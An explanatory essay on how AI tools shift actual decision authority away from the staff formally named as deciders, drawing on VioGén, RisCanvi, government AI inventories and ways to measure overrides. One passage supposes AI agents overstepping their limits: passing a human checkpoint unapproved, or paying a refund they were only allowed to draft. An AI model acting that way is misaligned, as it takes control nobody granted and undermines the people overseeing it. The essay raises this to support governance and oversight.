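# The gap between formal and actual AI decision authority inside organisations

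## What formal and actual authority mean

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in their decisions usually state that the software advises and a person decides. A member of staff approves the loan or grades the risk, and the file records that person's name. But if staff accept nearly every output, the software largely determines the outcome, whoever signs. The gap between formal and actual decision authority is the difference between who decides on paper and who, or what, decides in practice.

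Spanish police have used an arrangement of this kind since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer interviews her and fills in a form in VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system for tracking such cases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes the form as revised in 2019. It lists 35 risk indicators, and the officer marks each as present or absent. VioGén adds up the answers using fixed weights and returns one of five risk levels, from "not observed" to "extreme". The officer may raise the level but not lower it. The level determines the woman's police protection and the timing of the next check, within 72 hours for an extreme case and after 60 days for a low one.

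A 2014 study cited by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, found that police officers leave VioGén's risk level unchanged in 95% of cases. At one point Eticas's audit gives the figure as 95% of officers, which would be a different finding. In The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries a New York Times report, officials also put acceptance at about 95% and said that police are trained to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it. It is unclear whether anyone had measured the rate again. Sanz Gallardo (2026), in *AI that suggests solutions*, still relies on the 2014 figure, which describes the system long before VioGén 2 replaced it in June 2025. Police had made more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets the rules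 for the new version.

Whether VioGén counts as AI matters little for the question of authority, because an officer faces the same choice between accepting and changing an output however the software produced it. Some people would hesitate to call it AI because it calculates a weighted sum rather than using machine learning.

### The two kinds of authority

Formal authority is the right to make a decision, as set out in a policy, role description, system record or law. Actual authority is effective control over the decision, regardless of who formally holds that right. Aghion and Tirole (1997) drew this distinction for superiors and subordinates in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, where they called actual authority "real authority". In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information, so a superior who keeps the right to decide can still lose control of the decision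 to a better-informed subordinate. Lawyers tend to call actual authority de facto authority.

Writers on AI have since treated software as the subordinate. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies the two terms to workplaces where staff use AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) warns that when AI proposes the options and frames the trade-offs in management decisions, it can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

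The analogy is imperfect because a risk score, unlike a subordinate, has no wants. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, point out that delegation and organisational rules can give authority to a machine's output without the machine having any matching understanding. A workable test is to ask what would change the outcome. If the level would stay the same when a different officer used the same completed form, but would move when the ministry altered the weights, then the weights control that step. "The system decides" is shorthand for this.

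Some of the control therefore belongs to people outside the police station. Eticas reports how the designers of an earlier version of the form chose the cut-offs between levels. They wanted few women in real danger to fall below the first cut-off, and most grave cases to land above medium. They also wanted the spread of cases across the levels to be in proportion to the resources available for protection. This last criterion partly determined in advance how many women would get close protection.

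The officer also keeps some actual authority by deciding whether an account of jealousy or threats counts as "present". Sanz Gallardo notes that small differences in these answers can shift the level, so an officer may have influenced every score without ever overriding one.

### Assist, recommend, automate

How much a person decides depends on the software's mode. In assist mode, the AI supplies information or a draft, and a person makes the decision. In recommend mode, it proposes a specific decision, which a person accepts or rejects. In automate mode, its output takes effect without a person approving the individual case.

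VioGén operates in all three modes. Prison staff, courts and social services share information through it, and an officer who reads that information before reaching a view is using it in assist mode. The risk level it gives is a recommendation. Once the level is settled, VioGén automatically activates the corresponding police protection measures, although officers also draw up a personal security plan. "Advisory" therefore describes only some of what VioGén does, and it makes more sense to assign a mode to each decision than to the whole system.

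A second set of terms describes a person's role in relation to a loop. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part in the individual case. Assist and recommend modes put a human in the loop. Automate mode puts a human on the loop if someone is watching and can stop the output, and out of the loop otherwise.

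The idea that control comes in degrees is older than either vocabulary. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and treated the operator's control as depending partly on the degree of automation. Their work gave rise to a ten-level scale that human-factors researchers still use. In its usual wording, the computer offers no help at level 1, suggests one option at level 4, carries out its suggestion if the human approves at level 5, gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6, and acts while ignoring the human at level 10. The three vocabularies line up roughly as follows.

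| Mode | What the person does in the individual case | Position | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Forms the decision, with information or options from the AI | In the loop | 2–3 |
| Recommend | Accepts or rejects one proposal | In the loop | 4–5 |
| Automate, with a monitor | Can stop or reverse the output | On the loop | 6–7 |
| Automate, without a monitor | Nothing | Out of the loop | 8–10 |

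A single number per system turned out to be too coarse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) summarises them as information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and implementation. This separation helps describe VioGén, where the officer gathers the information largely by hand and formally selects the risk level, but the software does the analysis before that selection and the measures follow automatically after it.

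All of these schemes describe where a person stands in a process, but not what the person does there. An officer who rereads the interview notes before confirming a "low" is in the loop, and so is an officer who confirms it in two seconds because there is a queue. Zheng and colleagues propose conditions for telling the two situations apart. Approval is substantive when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. Without these, they write, the checkpoint risks becoming ceremonial. The conditions come from design reasoning, and the paper reports no field test of them, but an outsider could use them to check what "a human approves every case" means in practice.

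*El Estado algorítmico*, a legal study that covers VioGén and the Catalan prison tool RisCanvi, concludes that the human oversight required by the European Union's AI Act is ineffective in practice. It draws on legal sources, technical assessments and institutional documents, which can show that oversight is weak on paper and doubtful in known cases, but not how often it fails.

### Who decides, whether the decision is good, and who gets the blame

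Criticism of VioGén tends to mix these three questions. The 95% figure usually appears beside a count of deaths. The New York Times found, in a judicial review of 98 homicides, that VioGén had put 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of women killed by partners or former partners since 2007 after an assessment.) The 55 deaths are evidence about the quality of the scores but not about who decided, since an officer working alone might have judged the same women to be safe.

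In 2021, about 87% of active cases were in the two lowest risk levels, according to government statistics that Eticas reproduces. Among the 98 homicides, the share was 56%. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different periods, but it suggests that the score carries some information about danger and still misses more than half of the worst cases.

The gap between formal and actual authority is clearer in RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to estimate risks such as an inmate reoffending. The estimate feeds into decisions on furlough and parole. Staff interview inmates and enter ratings, a statistical model rates the risk as low, medium or high, and about a hundred officials called validators set the final level. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan administration, says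 that the result guides the decision without conditioning it, and that the validators' level matches the algorithm's in 95% of cases, if not more.

The Catalan authorities tested RisCanvi in a 16-month trial with 675 randomly chosen prisoners and a comparison group of 225. According to a separate text by Eticas, they claimed that the reliability of predictions rose from 67% with clinical judgement alone to 75% with the algorithm's support. That is the administration's assessment of its own tool, and independent researchers are less enthusiastic. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi for years, describes it as comparable in accuracy to human experts and useful for consistency.

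Even if the authorities are right that validators do well to follow the score, a validator who defers because the tool is usually right has still handed authority to it. Castillo Ocaranza notes that the tool tends to be more lenient than prison officials. If two judges are equally accurate but one is more lenient, replacing one with the other changes who is released, and a measure of accuracy would not show the difference.

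A person who defers by choice can stop deferring tomorrow, so one could reasonably object that actual authority may not have moved. *Behavioural feasible set* describes a similar premise from the theory of organisations, that an organisation ultimately sets its own decision boundaries and can revise them. The objection holds as long as the reviewer would notice a case that called for taking the decision back, and would act on it. Otherwise the reviewer has only formal authority. An acceptance rate cannot distinguish these two situations, or even deference from honest agreement. Telling deference from agreement requires some record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the score.

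An organisation can be legally liable for a decision that its software did not recommend and its leadership did not make. del Pozo Pérez (2023) recounts a September 2020 judgment in which Spain's Audiencia Nacional, a national court, held the Interior Ministry liable for poor protection of a woman who had reported her husband and asked for a protection order. VioGén returned "low risk", but the officers overrode it and recorded "not observed" without making further enquiries. Eticas says the later protocol rules out lowering the level, though not raising it. The ministry was liable even though it had neither planned the outcome nor been present when the officers made the decision.

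A more common worry is that a person will have to answer for an outcome the software decided. Zheng and colleagues warn that reviewers whose approval is only ceremonial may be held responsible for results they cannot meaningfully control. Formal authority can also make the software's results harder to challenge. AlgorithmWatch reports that an inmate would find it very hard to appeal against a RisCanvi result, because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker. Eticas finds it unclear who is responsible for the level of protection a woman in VioGén receives.

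### Four ways for paper and practice to part

In the most discussed form of the gap, an organisation's documents give a decision to a person, but a system's recommendation in effect determines it. VioGén and RisCanvi may be examples.

Conversely, an organisation may require staff to use a tool that then plays no part in what they do. RisCanvi comes close to being an example. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 (79%) of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had not yet carried one out or because the last one had expired after six months. This does not show that staff refused to use RisCanvi, since a backlog would produce the same number. But the rule provided for a current score and these prisoners had none, so in their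 cases the tool had formal standing but no influence. The 95% agreement that Camps describes can only concern cases in which somebody ran the assessment.

AI can also play a part in a decision without any formal standing. For example, a caseworker might paste a file into a public chatbot and copy the answer into the decision letter. The organisation's records would show a person deciding alone, with no AI recommendation to compare with the decision. This leaves very little to examine afterwards, whereas VioGén at least records both the score and the officer's final level.

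With agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and can change things in other systems, the gap can arise even without a reviewer. Zheng and colleagues treat authority as specific to an action, so permission to propose something does not include permission to execute, approve, redirect or stop it. In AutoResearchClaw, a research system they discuss, AI agents may move between stages on their own except at designated checkpoints, where a human researcher decides whether work proceeds. An agent that passed a checkpoint without that approval would be exercising control that nobody had granted. Similarly, a customer-service agent may be authorised only to draft refunds but have a login that also lets it pay them. If it pays one, nobody has consented to the payment, whereas a reviewer who approves a bad recommendation without scrutiny has at least consented to it.

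Such an act can be called a breach only if the agent's mandate was precise enough. Zheng and colleagues observe that multi-agent systems often label their parts "planner", "critic" or "analyst" without defining their decision rights. A "critic" may find a flaw without having the authority to halt the work. If only the job title was written down, there is no agreed line between an agent doing its job and exceeding it.

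## Listing the decisions that use AI and recording who is meant to decide

An organisation needs a record of the intended roles to see whether software has exceeded its role or a reviewer has given up theirs. An AI decision inventory lists each decision that uses AI, its mode and the person responsible. Governments publish similar lists, usually of AI systems or AI uses, and auditors and researchers have examined a few of them closely. Most of the evidence on how to build an inventory, and on how it goes wrong, therefore comes from the public sector.

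### What counts as one entry

Anyone starting an inventory has to choose whether to list systems (pieces of software), use cases (what people use the software for) or decisions (choices about a case that could have gone another way).

In *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) mapped automated decision-making systems across state and local governments in New South Wales, Australia, and let officials judge for themselves what counted as a system. Staff at the registry of births, deaths and marriages disagreed about whether to report LifeLink, a system with several functions, or the online service for registering births. Small councils tended to report small tools, whereas transport agencies reported large systems with many automated functions. The researchers therefore call their work a mapping and warn against reading it as a count.

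The US government lists AI use cases. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Agencies still disagree about where one scenario ends. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the US tax authority (the IRS), describes a tool originally used to select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units now use it to choose whom to audit for non-compliance, and all three uses share one entry. IRS officials defended this because the uses have a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because each use starts at a different time, affects different taxpayers and may carry different risks. I think GAO has the better case where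 authority is concerned, because each unit presumably has its own staff acting on the selections, and one entry cannot show who decides in each.

A list of systems can miss decisions in other ways too. VioGén would take up one line, although it operates in all three modes. General-purpose tools are a bigger problem. OMB lets agencies report twenty common uses of AI collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and sorting incoming email, because it considers reporting them individually impracticable. That is reasonable for most email, but a single entry for summarising would not show that a caseworker reads only the summary before refusing a claim. Agencies must still list any high-impact use individually, so whether this use gets listed depends on somebody noticing that the summary affects the decision.

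People also leave systems off the list because a person is involved. *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024), the NSW Ombudsman's report to parliament for which Weatherall and colleagues did the research, notes that agencies sometimes wrongly assume a system does not count if a human is present at some point in the process. This mistake leaves out systems in assist and recommend modes, where formal and actual authority can differ without anyone noticing.

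Using the decision as the unit avoids most of these problems but makes the list longer. Grouping similar cases can keep it manageable, so that "decline an overdraft" is a single entry however many applicants there are. It also helps to begin with decisions that matter to somebody. OMB's research exemption includes a suitable test, since agencies must still list a research use if the AI controls or significantly influences a decision or outcome about individuals. Where a law requires a register, the law's definitions set the minimum. A separate list of systems is still useful if each decision links to the software behind it, because staff can then see which decisions a change of version affects.

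### Finding the uses

Procurement records are a natural place to start looking for uses of AI, but contracts often describe the result a buyer wants without mentioning AI. IRS procurement officials told GAO they doubted keyword searches for this reason. The officials managing the agency's contract with ID.me, which verifies taxpayers' identities, did not know that the company was using AI. By May 2025 the IRS had made no effort to review all its existing contracts, and thousands of documents remained unexamined. However, an official who had tried keyword searches thought they would work, and the IRS had contract-management software that used AI to search the full text. GAO found this software listed in the AI inventory.

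Staff questionnaires can find systems that the organisation built itself, if people answer. Weatherall and colleagues sent one to 206 state departments and agencies, and 77 replied, reporting 136 systems. Of 128 local councils, 35 replied, and 14 of those reported another 77 systems. The NSW Ombudsman then sent every department the answers from its own area, asked what was missing and said that it would publish the list. All of the departments responded, including some that had ignored the questionnaire, and the total rose from 213 to 275. (The Ombudsman counts 77 additions, more than the net rise of 62, perhaps because agencies had dropped some planned systems in the meantime.) The departments may have responded because of the draft list, the coming publication or the Ombudsman's standing, and it is hard to tell which mattered. Few departments seemed to have a single unit that knew about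 all their systems, and some officials said informally that they feared sharing details would bring scrutiny or calls to stop using the systems.

Weatherall and colleagues also searched official websites, annual reports and tender records for terms such as "algorithm" and "machine learning". They found 977 possible uses of automated decision-making and judged 530 of them highly relevant, but they could match only 12% to 18% of the systems in the questionnaire to anything in the public material. This is partly because the search also picked up clinical software and abandoned plans, and partly because agencies tended to write about "digital" services or "online registration" rather than automation. Still, with so little overlap, each method probably missed many systems.

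Software logs can help find AI tools that nobody declared. Sign-in records, licence counts and network traffic show which teams open an AI service and how often. They do not show which decision the output fed into, so they are mainly useful for deciding whom to interview.

The next step is to interview staff to find out which decisions each tool is used for. By reading documents and questioning officials, GAO's auditors learned that the IRS's criminal investigators use AI tools to gather online information for building cases. None of these tools was in the inventory in June 2025. The investigators said that the earlier reporting rules had been unclear, and that a listing might reveal too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed one for sensitive uses. It is probably better to ask staff what they look at before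 deciding than whether they use AI, since the ID.me officials would have sincerely answered no to the second question.

Approval records are a poor substitute for a list of the decisions that use AI. According to State of AI's *AI Decision Rights*, an early 2026 survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. EY questioned 500 US technology leaders at director level or above, all in technology companies with at least 5,000 employees, so the figure is weak evidence about hospitals or town councils. It also depends on how much those leaders know about projects that nobody asked them to approve. In the same survey, 70% of companies had a central model for approving AI. If both figures are roughly right, an inventory built from such a company's approval files would miss about half of its departmental projects,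 as well as any AI use that individual staff hide.

### Dividing a decision before assigning it

Each decision on the list can have several deciders, because different people control different parts of it. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, divides a decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting means gathering information, weighing options, recommending or authorising a course, and carrying it out. Learning means monitoring the results, answering for them and changing the arrangement over time.

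In VioGén, the officer and the software both act on each case, but the ministry and the form's designers do most to frame the decision. An inventory that named only the officer would omit the people with the most influence over the usual result.

However, acting is a very broad category. It includes both recommending and authorising, and that difference separates recommend mode from automate mode. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) divide actions that change something in a company more finely. A trigger starts the process, a decision follows, and execution puts the decision into effect. An optional control, meaning a check or safeguard, can come after the decision, the execution, or both. They call this the TDE (trigger, decision, execution) loop.

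Marx and colleagues then ask who is responsible for each stage. Under user agency, a person owns the loop and the AI at most helps on request. Under system agency, the AI is mainly responsible for the loop and works largely alone. Under mixed agency, the two collaborate. In one of their examples, an AI in a car factory checks each arriving part for paint defects, and the part either goes on to the next production stage or is sorted out. They recommend system agency here because the company has thousands of labelled examples and mistakes are easy to forgive. If the factory introduces a new kind of part, the AI continues to judge and sort, but a person takes over control until the AI proves reliable on it.

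Their contrasting example is choosing a site for a new factory, where the situation is unfamiliar and a mistake is expensive. The AI might screen locations or challenge the managers' reasoning, but the researchers think a company is unlikely to hand it the whole loop. Both examples come from problems they had observed in manufacturing companies. The paper is a position paper, and nobody has tested whether companies that allocate agency this way make fewer mistakes.

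Still, the loop is useful for an inventory because it shows where a check falls. A person who checks between decision and execution can stop a bad outcome, while one who checks after execution can only reverse it, if that is possible. "Human oversight" in a policy could mean either kind of check, so it helps to record which kind it means.

### The AI Decision Matrix

MIT CISR proposes allocating these parts according to the decision's ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how far the data leave the answer open. Risk is how serious a mistake would be, including how hard it would be to reverse. Combining the two gives four types of decision, which the briefing illustrates with One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

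| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | The company fixes the framing in advance and automates acting and learning; a process owner watches for patterns | Selecting groups of customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Leaders set the risk tolerance and guardrails; people monitor and handle exceptions; a risk owner does the learning | Whether an agent may upgrade a customer's plan or open a support ticket |
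| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI frame the task together; people monitor the acting and do the learning | Ideas and content for campaigns |
| Strategic | High | High | Executive sponsors frame and learn; AI supports the acting | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

One NZ's leaders decided that the company must never give a customer a wrong price, and that rule helps determine which customer interactions run automatically and which need a person. AI agents resolve more than 60% of customer questions in the company's app. The company starts new agents on small groups of customers and extends them to more customers after checking the results.

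The matrix is based on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, which is enough to develop a framework but not to test it. MIT CISR predicts that companies that get the allocation right will move faster and reduce risk, but it does not compare companies that follow the matrix with companies that do not. The interviewees were chief information officers, heads of AI and data, and similar executives, along with members of their teams. They can describe how they meant to divide a decision, but finding out whether a marketing team reads the customer groups it approves would require asking that team or checking its records.

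One NZ's practice also moves between the cells of the matrix. Marketing staff still review the AI's customer groups before launching a campaign, although the decision is routine. The network decision is human-led, but the company has steadily added more closed-loop automation, in which software acts on its own readings, across its network agents. Marketing is also developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish, which MIT CISR treats as a shift from exploratory towards strategic decisions. Each cell is therefore the recommended mode for a decision at a particular date, and an inventory that copied it without the date would soon be misleading.

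The network example also shows why a list of systems is not enough. Fifteen agents analyse network data and other agents coordinate them. Such a list could have an entry for every agent but none for the decision about power use that they all contribute to.

A more serious weakness, at least for public bodies and lenders, is that MIT CISR defines risk by financial, operational or reputational impact, which falls mostly on the organisation. Wrongly refusing a small loan costs a bank very little, so the bank could class the decision as routine and suitable for automation, even though the applicant may lose a business. An inventory can deal with this by separately recording the consequences for the person affected.

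### A model entry

The entry below is for an invented lender. It applies the divisions above to a single decision.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to decline a small-business overdraft of up to £25,000 |
| Volume | About 200 proposed refusals a month |
| Software | A supplier's credit-scoring model, version 4.2, and a language model that summarises the applicant's accounts |
| AI output | "Decline", with a score and the main reasons |
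| Declared mode | Recommend (approvals below £5,000 run in automate mode and have their own entry) |
| Framing | The credit risk committee sets the cut-off score and the data that the model may use |
| Trigger | The applicant submits the online form |
| Decision | The model proposes a refusal; a credit officer accepts it, approves the overdraft or refers the case upwards |
| Control | The officer's check comes before execution; a team leader rereads twenty refusals a month afterwards |
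| Execution | The loan system sends the letter once the officer confirms |
| Learning | The owner reviews complaints every quarter and can ask the committee to move the cut-off |
| Reviewer | Credit officers in the small-business team |
| What the reviewer sees | The application, a year of account data, the summary, the score and the reasons |
| Owner | Ruth Adeyemi, head of small-business lending |
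| Power to suspend the AI | The owner, without further approval |
| Cost of a wrong refusal | To the lender, a lost customer; to the applicant, possibly unpaid wages or closure |
| Appeal | To a different officer, within 30 days |
| Record | The loan system keeps the AI's recommendation, the officer's decision and the officer's reason in separate fields |
| Observed practice | January to March 2026: officers changed 18 of 600 recommendations, an override rate of 3% |
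| Dates | In use since May 2024; last check April 2026; next check October 2026, or on any change of model, cut-off or team |

Most of these fields describe what the lender intends. Only the row on observed practice shows what the officers did, and it depends on the row above it. In *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*, a human resources trade article from People Managing People, the enterprise architect Kaan Esendemir says that when someone overrides an AI system, companies usually record the final outcome but do not always track the disagreement. If the lender's system replaced "decline" with "approve", the overdraft would look like any other approval and nobody could calculate the 3%.

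Like VioGén's 95%, the 3% doesn't show whether officers agreed with the system or deferred to it. It still belongs in the entry because a reader can compare it with the declared mode and ask the officers about it. If an AI agent carried out the decision, the entry would also need to list the agent's permissions.

### Naming an owner

The model entry lists the owner separately from the reviewer. The reviewer decides individual cases, while the owner is accountable for the whole arrangement and can change or stop it. MIT CISR reports that One NZ deploys no agent without a named business owner who is accountable for its outcomes and for learning from them. For an agent that reconciles financial records, the owner was the chief financial officer, and a finance leader within the AI and data team managed it day to day. One advantage of an owner from the business is that they know what a wrong reconciliation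 would cost.

Many organisations write down such roles in a decision-rights table. The best-known format is RACI, which stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Each row is a task, and each person or department gets one of the letters for that task. In the version State of AI publishes for AI in a medium-sized company, the chief information officer and the legal or compliance function approve high-risk tools, department heads approve low-risk ones, and the executive committee decides whether to expand a pilot or end it.

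That table covers decisions about AI. It would show who approved the overdraft model, but not who decides the case when the model recommends a refusal, so a company could complete every row and still have no record of authority over individual cases. Adding a row for each type of case would fix this fairly easily.

According to People Managing People, Deloitte identifies another limitation of static tables. A RACI table treats authority as fixed, but the division of authority between staff and AI shifts as people gain or lose confidence in a tool. Deloitte would build override rights and escalation routes into the system. This is sensible, but a dated table is still useful as a baseline for tracking the shift.

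An owner who cannot stop the AI has little authority over it. State of AI reports from EY's survey that in half of the companies the leaders of AI governance could halt a high-priority project by themselves, while 42% required the approval of the board or the chief executive. These figures concern whole projects, and a manager may need less approval to suspend a single recommendation feature. A separate field for who can suspend the AI makes this clear before anybody needs to do it.

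### Keeping entries current

The IRS inventory shows how far a list can lag behind practice. GAO found that 43 use cases had begun before August 2022, when the IRS first published an inventory, but did not appear in the internal one until 2023 or later. Another 11 took at least one to two years to appear. For example, work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats among users of IRS systems began in November 2022, but the tool was not added to the inventory until June 2025. Officials blamed changing rules about what to include and the time it took to explain the requirements within the agency.

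Filling in the fields was also a problem. GAO found quality issues in 62 of the 126 entries for use cases active in June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries did not state the expected benefit to the agency, and nearly a tenth lacked the status or stage of development. After staff cuts, the team in charge had suspended its quality reviews and accepted entries with little more than a name, contacts and a business unit, because it preferred a partial entry to none. That is a defensible choice for a small team, since someone can complete a thin entry later, but nobody will follow up on a tool they have never heard of. However, it means the agency knows less about its own AI than the number of entries suggests.

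An annual update will miss some changes that matter. The audit tool that two more business units adopted kept its name even though its purpose changed. It is better to check again after an event such as a new version, a different cut-off, a new group of users, or the removal of a review step. Somebody, most naturally the owner, has to report the event.

### What public inventories record

The US federal inventory for 2025 contains 3,611 AI use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Such growth reflects both new adoption and better reporting. The IRS went from 10 entries in 2022 to 126 in 2025, partly because it kept finding AI it already had. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, although federal requirements have been in development since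 2020, and its officials told GAO they could not determine why it had not published one sooner. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO had recommended that 15 of them update their inventories to include required information.

The federal total also excludes the Department of Defense, the intelligence community, and most basic and applied research because OMB exempts them. Agencies may withhold sensitive uses from the public. In 2024, the IRS listed 107 use cases in its internal inventory and 49 in its public one.

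Agencies can also change how they label a use of AI. From April 2026, they had to apply minimum risk controls to high-impact uses or stop using the AI. FedScoop reports that several agencies altered their inventories around that deadline, some by adding detail and some by removing the high-impact label. The removal alone does not show whether the label was wrong or the agency wanted to avoid the controls.

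OMB's form has no field for the mode, the reviewer or the override rate. The agency gives an email address for the use case, which it may replace with a general address in the public version. A free-text description of the AI's outputs might mention a recommendation. For deployed high-impact uses, the agency also answers questions about testing, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes and appeals. Most are multiple-choice questions about whether an arrangement exists. An agency could truthfully confirm that it trains its operators and has an appeal process even if no operator had ever rejected an output.

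Some European registers collect more useful statements of declared mode than OMB does. The Dutch government's algorithm register includes a field for human intervention, where the organisation describes how people can check and adjust the results. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies complete for publication, has a similar field on human decisions and review. In both cases the organisation describes its own procedure in prose, but the descriptions contain no measurement of what reviewers do.

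The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK financial firms, surveyed firms about their use of AI in 2024. By the firms' own classification, 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous. A bank whose staff confirmed every recommendation without reading it could correctly report that use as less than fully autonomous, so the 2% is best read as the share of uses in which firms claim no human role.

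Weatherall and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from similar evidence. Among the state systems in their questionnaire, 45 used structured decision-making tools, which guide an official through a choice, and 24 used fully automated rules. They infer that public servants retain much authority over government decisions, but acknowledge open questions about how people interact with automated systems. The type of tool shows only that an official has a formal place in the process. To measure how much authority the official keeps, the researchers would have needed to compare the tool's proposals with the official's decisions in the same cases, and their questionnaire did not collect that data.

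## Measuring who actually decides

Some measures of actual authority come from records that an organisation already keeps. Others need a test, because a normal case file does not show what the reviewer would have decided without the AI. An invented agency that awards heating grants can illustrate all of them. Its software recommends approving or refusing each application, and a caseworker accepts or overrides the recommendation.

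### Override rate

The override rate is the share of reviewed recommendations that reviewers reject or change. The agency's northern office overrode 200 of 10,000 recommendations last year, or 2%.

Like the invented lender, the agency needs to record the recommendation and the final decision separately and link the two records. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which proposes ways to measure companies' AI use from software logs, warns that working systems often do not record this link. If a caseworker ignored a recommended approval and wrote a refusal letter from scratch, the log might show an unused recommendation and a letter, with nothing connecting them.

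Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard record for overrides. The record holds the AI's draft, the reviewer's changes, the final version, the reviewer's name and reason, and the time. An optional flag separates edits that refine the AI's decision from edits that replace it with a different one. Without the flag, an office whose staff only reworded 60% of its letters could report a 60% override rate without changing any outcome.

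An overall override rate can also hide a difference between favourable and unfavourable decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, a document on recruitment from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes how a hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, yet reject another candidate with a click because an automated process gave a low score. Suppose that 8,000 of the northern office's recommendations were approvals and 2,000 were refusals, and that caseworkers overrode 190 approvals but only 10 refusals. The override rate would be 2.4% for approvals and 0.5% for refusals, so the people with most to lose would be the least likely to have a recommendation overridden. Calculating the rate separately for each outcome takes almost no extra work.

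A high override rate is as hard to interpret as VioGén's low one. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), by the French data protection authority CNIL, notes that human intervention can make an automated system's results worse, because some people reject its suggestions on principle. Shahid and colleagues warn against treating overrides as the correct answers, since reviewers may be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

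Organisations usually record much less when a reviewer accepts an AI output than when the reviewer overrides it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and that organisations audit a sample of agreements. The written reasons would give auditors something to examine, but a caseworker with a long queue could paste the same sentence into every file. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot detect a person who approves something without reading it.

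### Review time per case

Review time is the time between opening a case and deciding it. The median is more useful than the average, which one file left open over lunch can distort. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI in software security, suggests comparing the median with the time available for the decision and watching the length of the queue. Reviewers need at least as long as a competent person takes to do the check. If grant files have twelve pages and the median review time is nine seconds, caseworkers cannot have read most of them.

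Some experimental evidence suggests that time and scrutiny go together. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, spending an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Part of the difference may be the time it took to repair the code after finding the defect, so these figures don't show that five more minutes would have caught the rest.

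Measuring on-screen activity was a poor substitute for measuring time. Typing speed and cursor distance did not distinguish the defects people fixed from those they missed. People spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. An organisation that counted clicks as a sign of engagement could therefore misjudge how engaged people were.

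Self-reported confidence was a worse measure. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not check more than the others.

Review time has the same limitation when an organisation compares reviewers. An experienced caseworker may recognise a hopeless application in thirty seconds, while a new colleague leaves one open for ten minutes without understanding it. A caseworker's times are easier to interpret when compared with their earlier times on similar cases. The share of cases that anyone opens is also worth tracking. *Adoption Telemetry* treats a high rate of autonomous completion combined with falling review rates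 as a pattern of rubber-stamping.

### Overrides against the system's error rate

If the agency knows how often its software is wrong, it can work out the minimum number of errors its caseworkers let through. Suppose 5% of the recommendations, or 500 of 10,000, are wrong. Caseworkers overrode 200, so even if every override corrected an error, 300 errors went through.

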